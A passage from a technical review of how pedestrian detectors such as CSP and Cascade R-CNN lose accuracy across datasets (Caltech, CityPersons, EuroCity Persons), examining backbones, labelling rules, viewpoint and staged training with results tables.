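| EuroCity→Caltech | 8.1% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 29.9% | 31.3% |

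CSP is 1.8 points better than Cascade R-CNN when both are trained and tested on CityPersons, but it is worse on the reasonable subset in all four cross-dataset tests. This is the best evidence in the paper that a detector's design matters as well as its backbone.

But the margins are much smaller than in the main table. When both detectors are trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, Cascade R-CNN leads CSP by 3.3 points if CSP uses a ResNet-50 backbone but by only 1.3 if it uses HRNet, so the backbone accounts for about 60% of the original gap. When they are trained on EuroCity and tested on CityPersons, the margin is just 0.6 points, and CSP finds more of the heavily occluded people.

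Repeated training runs show how much a detector's score can vary by chance. Feifel and colleagues trained detectors with four backbones 11 times each on CityPersons, using new random starting values each time. For the version with CSP's ResNet-50 features, the average miss rate was 11.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.7% to 11.3%. This interval for the average implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so two runs of an identical detector would typically differ by half a point. The other three backbones had standard deviations of roughly 0.15 to 0.7 points, and HRNet varied the least.

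HRNet's small spread between runs suggests that the 1.3-point and 2.3-point margins on Caltech are real. But Feifel and colleagues tested those 44 runs only on CityPersons, and for each run they kept the version of the network that scored best on the test images. Results on an unfamiliar dataset could vary more. Repeated runs of the cross-dataset tests would show whether they do, but the tables list only one score for each entry.

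Cascade R-CNN also transfers better from EuroCity Persons to CityPersons than the other way around. On CityPersons, it has a miss rate of 10.9% when trained on EuroCity Persons and 11.2% when trained on CityPersons itself. On EuroCity Persons, its miss rate rises from 6.9% to 17.4% when it is trained on CityPersons instead, even though Hasan and colleagues describe the two datasets as strikingly similar in camera position, resolution and geography.

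The first of those results is better than that of Braun and colleagues, whose Faster R-CNN lost 5.3 points in the same comparison.

### An implausible score on EuroCity Persons

One entry in the table looks wrong. CSP scores 19.4% on EuroCity Persons after training on that dataset and 19.6% after training on CityPersons. If both figures are right, CSP loses only 0.2 points when trained on CityPersons instead, while Cascade R-CNN loses 10.5.

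More likely, something went wrong with the 19.4% result. The same EuroCity-trained CSP scores 11.5% on CityPersons and 10.4% on Caltech, so it had learned to find people. Older detectors do far better on EuroCity Persons; SSD, a simple one-stage design, scores 10.5%. *F2DNet* (Khan, Munir and colleagues, 2022) trained a detector that combines CSP's box prediction method with an HRNet backbone and somewhat different training settings. Without its extra stage for removing false positives, the detector scored 7.2% when trained and tested on EuroCity Persons.

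The shape of the boxes is one possible cause. CSP predicts only a person's height and relies on the fixed proportions of CityPersons boxes, which EuroCity Persons boxes don't share. *Center and Scale Prediction* (2019), a paper on CSP co-written by Hasan and Liao, gives the fixed proportions of Caltech and CityPersons boxes as one reason for choosing those datasets. In a test on Caltech, letting CSP predict width as well as height only changed its miss rate from 4.6% to 4.7%, so relying on fixed proportions helped very little.

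But the wrong width can't easily explain such a large error. If a box with CSP's proportions has the right height and centre, its IoU is below 0.5 only when the labelled box's width is more than 82% of its height or less than about 20%. Few people standing or walking have boxes that wide or narrow, although a smaller mismatch in width would still leave less room for other errors.

Difficulty detecting small people fits the results better. Khan and colleagues point out that the usual EuroCity Persons rules count people from 40 pixels tall in the reasonable subset, compared with 50 in the other two datasets, and from 30 pixels in the small subset. CSP misses about half of the small people on EuroCity Persons whichever dataset it was trained on, and the EuroCity-trained version does well on both tests that exclude people under 50 pixels. If its training had also excluded them, the results would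 look much like this.

That is only a guess, partly because Hasan and colleagues list the 50-pixel limits without saying whether they changed them for EuroCity Persons. They repeated the 19.4% figure in *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond*, a longer 2022 version of the study that adds a transformer backbone.

Until someone reruns the test, CSP's apparent lack of a drop in accuracy on EuroCity Persons isn't evidence that it transfers well. The 19.6% score is also doubtful, because the same fault could affect both scores. Three usable tests remain that compare CSP and Cascade R-CNN with the same backbone, with margins of 0.6, 1.3 and 2.3 points.

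### Earlier and later tests

*Center and Scale Prediction* had already reported one of the cross-dataset tests. CSP trained on CityPersons scored 11.9% on Caltech, close to the 12.1% in the 2021 table, and ALFNet scored 17.8%, the same as in 2021. The earlier ALFNet test used the model that ALFNet's developers had released, so the 2021 figure may be the same measurement rather than a replication.

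The 2019 paper drew a different conclusion from the same numbers. ALFNet was only one point behind CSP on CityPersons but 5.9 points behind on Caltech, which the paper presented as evidence that CSP generalizes well. Both conclusions are fair, because CSP transfers better than ALFNet but worse than Cascade R-CNN.

Runs by Feifel and colleagues support two of the same-dataset scores. Their runs with CSP's features averaged 11.0%, the same as the published score. Their HRNet version averaged 9.1%, and its best run matched BGCNet's published 8.8% without using the predicted size the way BGCNet does. They didn't test on other datasets.

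Two newer tailored detectors, F2DNet and the later LSFM, provide a better test of the paper's main claim. *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) introduced LSFM and compared both detectors with CSP and Cascade R-CNN. All four have HRNet backbones.

| Trained→tested | CSP | Cascade R-CNN | F2DNet | LSFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
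| EuroCity→CityPersons | 11.5% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| CityPersons→EuroCity | 19.6% | 17.4% | 11.6% | 17.0% |
| CityPersons→Caltech | 10.1% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| EuroCity→Caltech | 10.4% | 8.1% | 16.9% | 13.1% |

Both newer detectors outperform Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons and EuroCity Persons but do worse on Caltech, so the claim that a general detector transfers better holds for one of the three test sets.

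When the four detectors train and test on CityPersons, LSFM has the lowest miss rate at 8.5%, followed by F2DNet at 8.7%, CSP at 9.4% and Cascade R-CNN at 11.2%. When they are tested on Caltech without training on it, the order reverses. F2DNet shows the most extreme change. Its miss rate on Caltech is 2.2% when it trains there, about a third of Cascade R-CNN's, but 16.9% when it trains on EuroCity Persons, about twice Cascade R-CNN's.

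F2DNet and LSFM are also exceptions to the pattern of tailored detectors keeping their order among themselves. Both beat PRNet and, slightly, BGCNet on CityPersons, but do worse than those two on Caltech. With these two added to the original eight, the rank correlation for detectors trained on CityPersons is still about 0.56.

Khan and colleagues took the CSP and Cascade R-CNN scores in these comparisons from the 2021 paper and didn't run those detectors again. Differences in training or scoring could therefore explain some of the gaps, especially on EuroCity Persons, where the doubtful CSP score came from. F2DNet's 11.6% on EuroCity Persons is also odd, because LSFM, from the same group, does better than F2DNet when both train on that dataset (4.7% to 6.1%) but far worse when both train on CityPersons. Most of that difference seems to come from small pedestrians, of whom LSFM misses 42.1%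 and F2DNet only 14.7%.

The newer results also weaken one explanation for CSP's poor results. In their 2022 version, Hasan and colleagues suggest that CSP does poorly because it has only one stage. A detector like Cascade R-CNN extracts the features for each candidate region and aligns them with the box before making its final prediction, which may help when people look different from those in the training data. F2DNet also does this in its second stage, but only to remove false positives, not to adjust boxes. When trained on either of the other datasets and tested on Caltech, F2DNet did worse than CSP.

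Which of the two detectors does better can depend on the training data. In the 2022 version, CSP trained on CrowdHuman's web images beats Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons, 11.8% to 15.1% (lower is better).

The 2021 study gives good reason to distrust rankings from tests on the same dataset used for training, but weaker reason to prefer general detectors as a class. Cascade R-CNN performs strongly on Caltech but only moderately on the other two datasets. All three datasets consist of street scenes filmed from cars, so even a detector that ranked first on all of them might not have done so in a warehouse. More varied tests are still scarce. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in changed conditions, reports few benchmarks for detectors that get no data from the place where they will work, and raises the question of how to test them on many unseen datasets.

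### The training set made a bigger difference

In the two main tables, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate on CityPersons is 36.5% after training on Caltech, 10.9% after EuroCity Persons and 11.2% after CityPersons itself. The Caltech and EuroCity Persons versions differ by 25.6 points, although neither was trained on CityPersons.

Changing the detector has a smaller effect than changing the training images. Among the seven detectors trained on Caltech, the best and worst are 15.9 points apart on CityPersons. Replacing BGCNet, the leader on Caltech, with Cascade R-CNN gains 4.9 points on CityPersons, and also changing the training images gains far more.

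The choice of training set matters much less on Caltech's test images. Cascade R-CNN scores 8.8% with CityPersons training and 8.1% with EuroCity Persons training, while the eight detectors trained on CityPersons range from 8.8% to 21.1%. The large effect on CityPersons comes from how poorly Caltech works as a training set, but these scores, like the earlier transfer tables, don't show why.

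## Experiments that look for the cause of the drop

Finding the cause of a drop takes an experiment that changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. Few experiments on pedestrian detection do this, and the best ones come from a single dataset, EuroCity Persons.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* lists five causes of domain shift. Images can look different because of lighting, weather or the sensor. Some types of object can be more common in the new place. Scenes can differ in layout, crowding and object size. Annotators can follow different rules. The fifth cause, arguably a result of the other four, is that the network's features stop separating objects from background. The list omits the detector's design, which could affect how much damage each kind of shift does.

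### Preset boxes and other changes for pedestrians

Faster R-CNN starts from preset boxes, called anchors, which come in several sizes and shapes and cover the whole image. Braun and colleagues point out that a person whom no anchor matches cannot contribute to training or be found in testing. They therefore fitted the anchors to their data, using eight sizes and two shapes chosen around the median width-to-height ratio of EuroCity Persons boxes, which is 0.34. Almost every person over 40 pixels tall in the training images then had a matching anchor.

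Anchors that fit one dataset this closely might not cover some pedestrian heights in another. A person 36 metres away is about 50 pixels tall in Caltech images but about 115 in CityPersons images, based on the distances given earlier for the two cameras.

The closest thing to a test of this idea is a pair of FRCNN detectors in the 2021 comparison, one modified for pedestrians and one standard. After training on CityPersons, the modified detector had a lower miss rate than the standard one on that dataset (15.4% against 24.1%) but a higher one on Caltech (21.1% against 17.6%). Hasan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the modifications, since nothing else differs between the two detectors.

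But there were at least five changes:

- anchors fitted to the training data
- enlarged input images
- a finer grid of features
- a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network during training
- special handling of ignore regions

The first three could plausibly tie a detector to the image size and typical pedestrian heights in its training set, but it is harder to see why the last two would. Braun and colleagues tested ignore regions separately on EuroCity Persons. When they left out the special handling of these regions, the miss rate rose from 9.4% to 10.9%.

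Training on Caltech and testing on CityPersons doesn't fit the explanation either. The tailored version does better on both Caltech (8.7% vs. 12.2%) and CityPersons (46.9% vs. 52.4%). If fitting a detector to one dataset generally made it worse on others, the tailored version should have done worse on CityPersons here too. Perhaps the changes hurt only when people are smaller in the test images than in the training images, as they are when a detector trained on CityPersons is tested on Caltech. Finding out would take several more training runs, each adding one change.

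Using anchors can't by itself be the cause of the drop. Cascade R-CNN uses anchors and transfers better than CSP, which has none, but ALFNet also uses anchors and transfers worse than CSP.

### A convolutional backbone and a transformer

In the longer 2022 version of their paper, Hasan and colleagues kept Cascade R-CNN and changed only the backbone, comparing HRNet with Swin. HRNet is a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the image, and it keeps a high-resolution copy of the features throughout. Swin is a transformer that divides the image into windows and computes how strongly the patches in each window relate to one another. It shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread between them.

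These are the miss rates on the reasonable subset:

| Trained on | Tested on | HRNet | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | CityPersons | 11.2% | 9.2% |
| EuroCity Persons | CityPersons | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| EuroCity Persons | EuroCity Persons | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| CityPersons | EuroCity Persons | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| CrowdHuman | CityPersons | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| CrowdHuman | EuroCity Persons | 17.9% | 21.1% |
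| Wider Pedestrian | CityPersons | 16.0% | 13.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian | EuroCity Persons | 16.1% | 18.1% |
| Caltech | CityPersons | 36.5% | 41.9% |
| Caltech | Caltech | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| CityPersons | Caltech | 8.8% | 9.1% |
| CrowdHuman | Caltech | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| Wider Pedestrian | Caltech | 3.2% | 9.8% |

Swin does better than HRNet in the first four tests, which involve similar European street scenes. It mostly does worse when the training images come from the web or surveillance cameras, and Hasan and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tolerate large shifts better. They write that HRNet wins in all of those settings, but Swin is 2.1 points better when trained on Wider Pedestrian and tested on CityPersons.

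The largest gaps between Swin and HRNet are all on Caltech, and the size of the shift doesn't seem to explain them. Swin's miss rate on Caltech stays between 8.0% and 10.1% whatever it trains on, including Caltech itself. Many of the people it misses are small. After training on CrowdHuman, Swin has a miss rate of 37.2% on Caltech's subset of small pedestrians, compared with 11.2% for HRNet. Without the Caltech tests, HRNet does better in three of the four comparisons that use web or surveillance training images, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, which is fairly weak evidence for a general rule about transformers.

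Another experiment suggests a problem with training. Hasan and colleagues trained both versions on CrowdHuman, then on EuroCity Persons, and finally on CityPersons, where they tested them. HRNet's miss rate was 8.0% and Swin's was 9.1%. Starting with Wider Pedestrian instead of CrowdHuman gave 7.5% and 8.9%. HRNet had the lower miss rate both times, even though both versions had trained on the target dataset. The extra data lowered HRNet's miss rate by more than three percentage points compared with training on CityPersons alone, and Swin's by at most 0.3.

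Hasan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that researchers had spent nearly a decade tuning the training settings of convolutional networks and much less time tuning those of transformers. The second is that transformers may overfit more easily. The first fits these results well. If it is right, the comparison mostly reflects how well researchers could train each backbone in 2022.

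### Different rules for drawing boxes

Different labelling rules can make a detection fail even when it is on the right person, and a difference in width is sometimes enough.

Suppose a tight box around someone bending over to pick up a parcel is 100 pixels tall and 90 wide. A detector that learned CityPersons proportions puts its box in the right place with the right height, but makes it only 41 pixels wide. The boxes share 4,100 square pixels and together cover 9,000, so the IoU is 0.46, below the required 0.5.

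For someone standing upright, the wrong width usually matters only when combined with another error. For example, if a person seen from the side has a tight box 100 pixels tall and 25 wide, a detector's box of the same size placed 15 pixels too low still has an IoU of 0.74. If the detector's box is also 41 pixels wide, the IoU falls to 0.47 and the detection fails.

CityPersons and EuroCity Persons are well suited to testing for this effect, because their images come from similar cameras but their boxes follow different rules. Braun and colleagues partly attributed their Faster R-CNN's 5.3-point loss on CityPersons to the different rules, but Cascade R-CNN lost nothing there. Either the rules matter little between these two datasets, or the larger training set made up for the difference. Scoring one trained detector twice on the same images, once with each kind of box, would show which explanation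 is right.

The *CityPersons* supplement comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels, because it compares visible-part boxes with full-body boxes on the same training images. But these two kinds of label differ much more than the labels of CityPersons and EuroCity Persons do.

Braun and colleagues also damaged the training labels of EuroCity Persons on purpose and left the test labels alone:

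| Change to the training labels | Share of boxes affected | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.4% |
| Boxes moved 4 pixels vertically and horizontally | 10% | 9.6% |
| | 20% | 9.8% |
| | 50% | 12.3% |
| Boxes deleted | 10% | 10.2% |
| | 25% | 11.7% |
| Extra boxes in random places | 20% | 9.4% |
| | 50% | 9.9% |
| Extra boxes on things that resemble people | 10% | 12.7% |

Deleting a quarter of the boxes does more harm than training on a quarter less data, which gives a miss rate of 10.0%. An unlabelled person can end up among the background examples, and the detector then learns to reject people who look similar. Labelling things that merely resemble people does the most damage per box. These results suggest rules about whom to label can matter as much as rules about where to draw the box. But the errors were mostly random, whereas a real difference in rules affects every box of a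 certain kind.

Missing labels are common in at least one of the older datasets. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares KITTI's training labels with a corrected set and counts 17,371 missing boxes, 5,533 misplaced ones and 829 with the wrong class. But only 944 of the missing objects are more than 40 pixels tall, and the counts cover all object classes and include areas that KITTI's annotators had marked as not worth labelling. Braun and colleagues estimate that EuroCity Persons annotators missed 0.7% of pedestrians over 32 pixels tall, which should have almost no effect, judging by the deletion tests.

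### Converting one dataset's labels to another's rules

Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024) sort these differences into four types in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets*. The first concerns what a class includes, such as whether a cyclist's box covers the bicycle. The second comes from instructions to annotators. In the driving dataset nuImages, annotators estimated the hidden parts of objects, while Waymo's annotators boxed only what they could see. The third arises when software labels simulated images and includes objects that a human would overlook. The fourth arises when software derives boxes from other data, such as 3D measurements.

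They then built a system that rewrites the labels of one dataset (the source) to follow the rules of another (the target):

1. A network learns from the source dataset to propose boxes in the source's style.
2. It proposes such boxes on the target's images, where the correct target labels are also available.
3. A second network learns to turn those boxes into the target's boxes, and to discard any that the target's annotators would not have drawn.
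4. The second network converts the real source labels.

Adding the converted data to the target's own training data raised AP by an average of 1.88 points across four dataset pairings and three detectors. The gain was 2.65 points at an IoU threshold of 0.75, as expected if the boxes fit better. Converting the labels also worked better than a standard method for aligning the two datasets' image features. The method in *Mind the Gap* (2026) handles class definitions as well as boxes and improves on baseline methods by up to 8.4 AP points.

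Neither result measures how much of a cross-dataset drop labels cause. Liao and colleagues also trained their detectors on target data, which follows the target dataset's labeling rules. Labels could cause a larger drop in a real cross-dataset test, where detectors are not trained on target data.

### How much is only a matter of class names?

Detectors for many kinds of object face another labelling problem when class names differ between datasets. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty and colleagues tried to measure how much of the drop this causes. They trained the same Faster R-CNN on each of four datasets: COCO, Cityscapes, Objects365 (photographs with 365 classes) and BDD100K (driving scenes that include night, rain and snow).

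One study first scored only the classes that have the same name in two datasets. It then used CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, to replace each predicted name with the most similar name in the test dataset if the similarity was at least 0.6. The boxes stayed the same.

Matching the names raised AP by 0.012 to 0.036 in the twelve cross-dataset tests. Five of them show how much of the gap to a detector trained on the test dataset that closes:

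| Trained→tested | AP before | AP after | AP of a detector trained on the test dataset | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects365→COCO | 0.286 | 0.322 | 0.376 | 40% |
| COCO→Objects365 | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.198 | 24% |
| COCO→Cityscapes | 0.206 | 0.235 | 0.402 | 15% |
| BDD100K→Cityscapes | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.402 | 9% |
| Cityscapes→COCO | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.376 | 4% |

Names account for very little of the drop in the worst transfers. The rest reflects differences in appearance and also different rules for drawing boxes, which the test does not correct for.

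The directions in this table follow the original header, which puts training sets in columns and test sets in rows. Chakraborty and colleagues read the table the other way round in their discussion. They give 0.275 as the score for Cityscapes→BDD100K and call Cityscapes the most transferable training set, with an average of 0.287. By the header, 0.287 is the average for detectors tested on Cityscapes, and Cityscapes is the worst of the four training sets, averaging 0.115. They also give conflicting accounts in their abstract and conclusion of whether the worst failures occur when moving from street scenes to varied photographs or the reverse.

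The header is probably right. It agrees with the abstract, and BDD100K's more varied images should make it a better training set for Cityscapes than Cityscapes is for BDD100K. Anyone citing the paper for a claim about direction should still check the numbers first.

The size of the gains is also slightly in doubt, because two tables in the paper give different APs for the Objects365 detector on BDD100K after matching: 0.132 in the main table and 0.580 in another. The lower figure is much more plausible, since a detector trained on BDD100K itself gets only 0.298.

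Pedestrian detectors have only one class, so class names should matter less, but the results still depend on who counts as a pedestrian. Braun and colleagues' detector has a miss rate of 9.4% when the scoring ignores detections of cyclists and other riders, and 11.0% when it counts them as false positives. Training the detector to recognize riders as a separate class lowers the 11.0% to 10.3%.

### Place, lighting and camera

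EuroCity Persons uses the same kind of camera and the same labelling rules in all 31 cities, so Braun and colleagues could change the place or the time of day while keeping almost everything else the same. To test the effect of place, they compared a western group of seven cities in Germany and Switzerland with an eastern group of five, including Prague and Budapest. They matched the groups for season, weather, time of day and crowding, and gave each training set 15,000 pedestrians. To test the effect of time of day, they compared day and night images, again with training sets of similar size.

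| Tested on | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group | Increase in miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western cities | 12.8% | 14.5% | 1.7 points |
| Eastern cities | 9.2% | 11.2% | 2.0 points |
| Day | 14.5% | 21.3% | 6.8 points |
| Night | 18.6% | 33.4% | 14.8 points |

The regional figures are averages over 20 ways of dividing the data. Both differences are statistically significant, with *p*-values of 0.0098 and 0.0020, but they are small. Detectors lose about two points when moved between these cities, and seven times as much when trained on daytime images and used at night. Unfamiliar European streets therefore seem unlikely to explain much of the 25-point to 35-point losses on CityPersons for detectors trained on Caltech. Los Angeles may differ more from Germany than Prague does. Caltech also has a different camera from CityPersons, far lower resolution and fewer different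 people.

Training on a mixture of day and night images gave 14.6% by day, almost as good as training on day images alone, but 23.1% at night, 4.5 points worse than training on night images alone.

Image size also affects the miss rate. Enlarging the EuroCity Persons images by a factor of 1.3 in both training and testing cut the miss rate from 23.4% to 17.1% for small people and from 9.4% to 8.1% for the reasonable subset. Enlarging an image adds no detail, so the improvement comes from how the detector handles size. Training and test images always had the same scale, so the experiment doesn't show how well the detector works when a new camera makes people appear smaller than those in the training data.

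*Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) reports that detector performance changes with illumination, shutter speed and gain (the amplification of the sensor's signal). Performance varied even under constant light, possibly because the training images came from a narrow range of camera settings.

For workplaces, the most important difference from the training data is probably camera height. *Viewpoint Adaptation for Rigid Object Detection* (2017) explains that a detector trained on images from a car learns mostly from horizontal views of people, taken from about waist level, whereas surveillance cameras often look down on them. Feature extraction can partly even out differences in lighting or resolution, but a different viewpoint changes the person's shape in the image.

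There seems to be no experiment that varies only the height or lens of the camera for a pedestrian detector. The nearest substitute is a test in *UnrealCV* (2016), which used a Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL photographs to detect the same sofa from different positions in a simulated room. The camera always pointed at the sofa, from 2 to 2.9 metres away.

| Camera angle above the horizontal | Lowest AP | Highest AP | Mean over directions |
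|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.319 | 0.930 | 0.68 |
| 30° | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.84 |
| 60° | 0.100 | 0.649 | 0.29 |

People could easily see the sofa from every position. The test shows that a change of viewpoint can ruin detection even when the object, room and lighting stay the same. But it used only one sofa and an old detector, so we can't use it to estimate how many workers a ceiling camera would miss.

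### People lost at the first stage

In a two-stage detector, several of these causes can do their damage at the first stage, before the second has classified anything. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* writes the whole process as

P(*y* | *x*) = ∫ P(*y* | *b*, *x*) P(*b* | *x*) d*b*

where *x* is an image from the new place, *b* is a set of proposed regions and *y* is the final set of detections. P(*b* | *x*) describes the first stage and P(*y* | *b*, *x*) the second. If the first stage gives almost no probability to regions around a certain person, improving the second can't bring that person back, because it only works on the regions it receives.

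Suppose 100 people are in view. The first stage proposes a usable region for 80 of them, and the second stage accepts 90% of those, so the detector finds 72 people. A perfect second stage would raise the total to only 80, while a first stage that covered 98 people would raise it to about 88 with no change to the second. Retraining only the final layers on images from a new site would therefore have a limited effect if the first stage were the problem.

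A proposal has to be near the person, but it doesn't need to be exact, since the second stage can move and resize it. Cascade R-CNN adjusts its boxes several times, which may be one reason it transfers well. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* says that changes in object size, resolution and field of view can make proposals less reliable, and notes that one-stage detectors have the same weakness because their anchors also reflect the training data. EdgeBoxes, an older proposal method, was sensitive to much smaller changes. In *Evaluation of Object Detection Proposals Under Condition Variations* (2015), its boxes became less reliable as the camera moved sideways in steps of 22 centimetres.

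The survey recommends measuring each stage separately on the new images: the share of people with a good proposal, classification accuracy when the detector is given the correct boxes, the error in box position, and how well confidence scores match the chance that a detection is correct. The cross-dataset tables for pedestrians give only the final miss rate. For the two FRCNN detectors trained on CityPersons, measuring the share of people in Caltech with a good proposal would show whether the tailored version misses people at the proposal stage, as the anchor-based explanation predicts.

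## Experiments with broader training data and newer models

Most of the detectors described so far were trained on street scenes filmed from a moving car. More varied training images, or a model already trained on a very large collection of pictures, might make detectors work better elsewhere. Several studies have tried one or the other without training on any images from the test dataset.

### Web and surveillance images

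Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on either CrowdHuman or Wider Pedestrian and tested it on three datasets filmed from cars. These are its miss rates on the reasonable subset:

| Tested on | Different people in the test dataset's own training images | Trained on that dataset | Trained on CrowdHuman | Trained on Wider Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 1,273 | 6.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
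| CityPersons | 19,238 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 16.0% |
| EuroCity Persons | Up to 201,323 | 6.9% | 17.9% | 16.1% |

The last count of people seems to cover all the daytime images, not just those for training.

Training a detector on CrowdHuman, a dataset of web images, nearly halves its miss rate on Caltech compared with training on Caltech itself. Caltech's training images are video frames that show the same few people repeatedly, while CrowdHuman has about 340,000 people in many poses and settings. The detector loses some accuracy because CrowdHuman's images look different from Caltech's, but it gains more from their variety.

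CityPersons and EuroCity Persons already show many more people, so web images add less useful variety and the mismatch hurts more than the variety helps. Training on CrowdHuman worsens results by 3.9 points on CityPersons and 11.0 on EuroCity Persons. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but their order matches what this explanation predicts.

The improvement on Caltech is also uneven. Training on CrowdHuman instead of Caltech lowers the miss rate for heavily occluded people from 55.3% to 32.3%, but raises it from 7.4% to 11.2% for people 50 to 75 pixels tall. The gain on the reasonable subset must therefore come from people taller than 75 pixels.

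The 3.4% also limits how much the rules for drawing boxes can matter on Caltech. CrowdHuman's boxes don't have Caltech's fixed proportions, yet the detector's boxes match almost all of Caltech's labels closely enough to count as detections.

CSP shows a similar pattern with the same HRNet backbone. On Caltech, it scores 4.8% after training on CrowdHuman and 3.4% after training on Wider Pedestrian. On CityPersons, it scores 11.8% after training on CrowdHuman and 17.0% after training on Wider Pedestrian, compared with 9.4% after training on CityPersons itself.

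Cascade R-CNN trained on both collections together scored the 12.8% on CityPersons given in the earlier comparison of backbones. This is better than training on either collection alone, but 1.6 points worse than training on CityPersons itself.

### Training in two stages

In the next experiment, Hasan and colleagues trained the detector in two stages, which they call progressive training. They first used web or surveillance images, then fine-tuned on EuroCity Persons, whose street scenes are much closer to the test images. They still used no CityPersons or Caltech images for training.

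| Training of Cascade R-CNN | CityPersons: reasonable | Small | Heavy | Caltech: reasonable | Small | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 11.2% | 14.0% | 37.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% | 55.3% |
| EuroCity Persons only | 10.9% | 11.4% | 40.9% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 10.3% | 12.6% | 40.7% | 2.9% | 11.4% | 30.8% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7% | 11.8% | 37.7% | 2.5% | 9.9% | 31.0% |
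| Both, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7% | 12.1% | 39.8% | – | – | – |
| All three merged | 10.9% | 12.7% | 43.1% | – | – | – |

Training on Wider Pedestrian and then on EuroCity Persons gives the best results on the reasonable subset. It beats training on the same dataset used for testing by 1.5 points on CityPersons and 3.7 on Caltech. Most of the benefit on Caltech comes from Wider Pedestrian, since training on it alone gives 3.2%, and most of the benefit on CityPersons comes from EuroCity Persons, which alone gives 10.9%.

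The order of training matters too. Merging all three datasets gives nearly six times as many images as EuroCity Persons alone, but the result on CityPersons is the same 10.9%. Only about 17% of the merged images come from EuroCity Persons, so the detector trains mostly on images less like the test images. Staged training ends with the dataset most like the test images, which may be why it works better.

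Compared with training on EuroCity Persons alone, though, the extra stage doesn't help with small people on either test set. For heavily hidden people, it doesn't help on Caltech and lowers the miss rate on CityPersons by at most 3.2 points. All the staged detectors still miss between 31% and 41% of heavily hidden people, which is a poor result for uses such as detecting a worker behind a pallet.

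The staged detectors had far more training data than the same-dataset detectors, so beating their scores doesn't mean that the drop has gone. A fairer comparison adds the test dataset's own training images as a final stage. Hasan and colleagues did this in their 2022 version, training on Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons, then the test dataset, and got 7.5% on CityPersons and 1.7% on Caltech. Without the final stage, the results were 2.2 points worse on CityPersons and 0.8 points worse on Caltech.

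The 2022 version also tried staged training with CSP. On CityPersons it worked about as well as for Cascade R-CNN, with miss rates of 10.4% and 9.8%. On Caltech the second stage did serious damage:

| First stage | CSP on Caltech after the first stage | After adding EuroCity Persons |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdHuman | 4.8% | 11.0% |
| Wider Pedestrian | 3.4% | 8.6% |

CSP scores 10.4% on Caltech with EuroCity Persons training alone, so the second stage seems to have undone most of what the web images contributed. It mainly hurts the detection of small people. Adding it after CrowdHuman raises their miss rate from 5.7% to 14.7%, while the rate for heavily hidden people barely changes. This would fit the earlier suspicion that something in CSP's training on EuroCity Persons made it reject small people. The extra stage used seemingly relevant data, yet it more than doubled the miss rate on one test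 set while lowering it on the other.

### Results with a small backbone

HRNet is too large to run on many cheap cameras and embedded computers, which is a problem for workplaces. Hasan and colleagues therefore repeated the CityPersons test using Cascade R-CNN with MobileNet v2, a backbone designed for phones and similar devices.

| Training | HRNet | MobileNet | MobileNet, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
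| CityPersons | 11.2% | 12.0% | 47.8% |
| EuroCity Persons only | 10.9% | 19.1% | 51.3% |
| CrowdHuman, then EuroCity Persons | 10.3% | 11.9% | 48.9% |
| Wider Pedestrian, then EuroCity Persons | 9.7% | 11.4% | 43.4% |

The small backbone is only 0.8 points behind the large one when both are trained and tested on CityPersons, but 8.2 points behind when both are trained only on EuroCity Persons.

The web or surveillance stage removes most of that gap, improving MobileNet's score by more than seven points and HRNet's by about one. Perhaps a small network needs more varied examples to learn features that work on other streets, while HRNet can learn them from EuroCity Persons alone. But each row gives only one score on one test set, and Hasan and colleagues don't report MobileNet's results on Caltech, where CSP's staged training went wrong.

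### Driving footage and synthetic pedestrians

In *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (May 2026), Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues report some of the largest recent drops. They trained YOLOv7, a fast one-stage detector, on KITTI, on BDD100K, and on mixtures of real and synthetic images, and measured AP for pedestrians at an IoU of 0.5.

| Training images | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD100K |
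|---|---|---|
| 6,000 from KITTI | 88.0 | 11.1 |
| 6,000 half KITTI, half synthetic | 45.1 | 18.4 |
| 6,000 from BDD100K | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| 8,000 from BDD100K | 49.0 | 68.7 |
| 8,000 half BDD100K, half synthetic | 50.8 | 54.9 |

On BDD100K's images, a detector trained on KITTI scores 56.2 points lower than one trained on BDD100K. The paper's larger figure of 76.9 comes from comparing the KITTI-trained detector's scores on two test sets.

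Even the 56.2 points are probably more than a company would see with a normal detector. Bhowmick and colleagues started YOLOv7 from random weights so that earlier training wouldn't affect the comparison. Developers usually start from a network already trained on a large photograph collection such as ImageNet or COCO, whereas the KITTI version of YOLOv7 was trained only on 6,000 KITTI frames.

The opposite direction is harder to judge, because the paper reports that a BDD100K-trained detector scores 64.1 on KITTI with 6,000 training images but 49.0 with 8,000. More data from the same source shouldn't normally lower the score by 15 points, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

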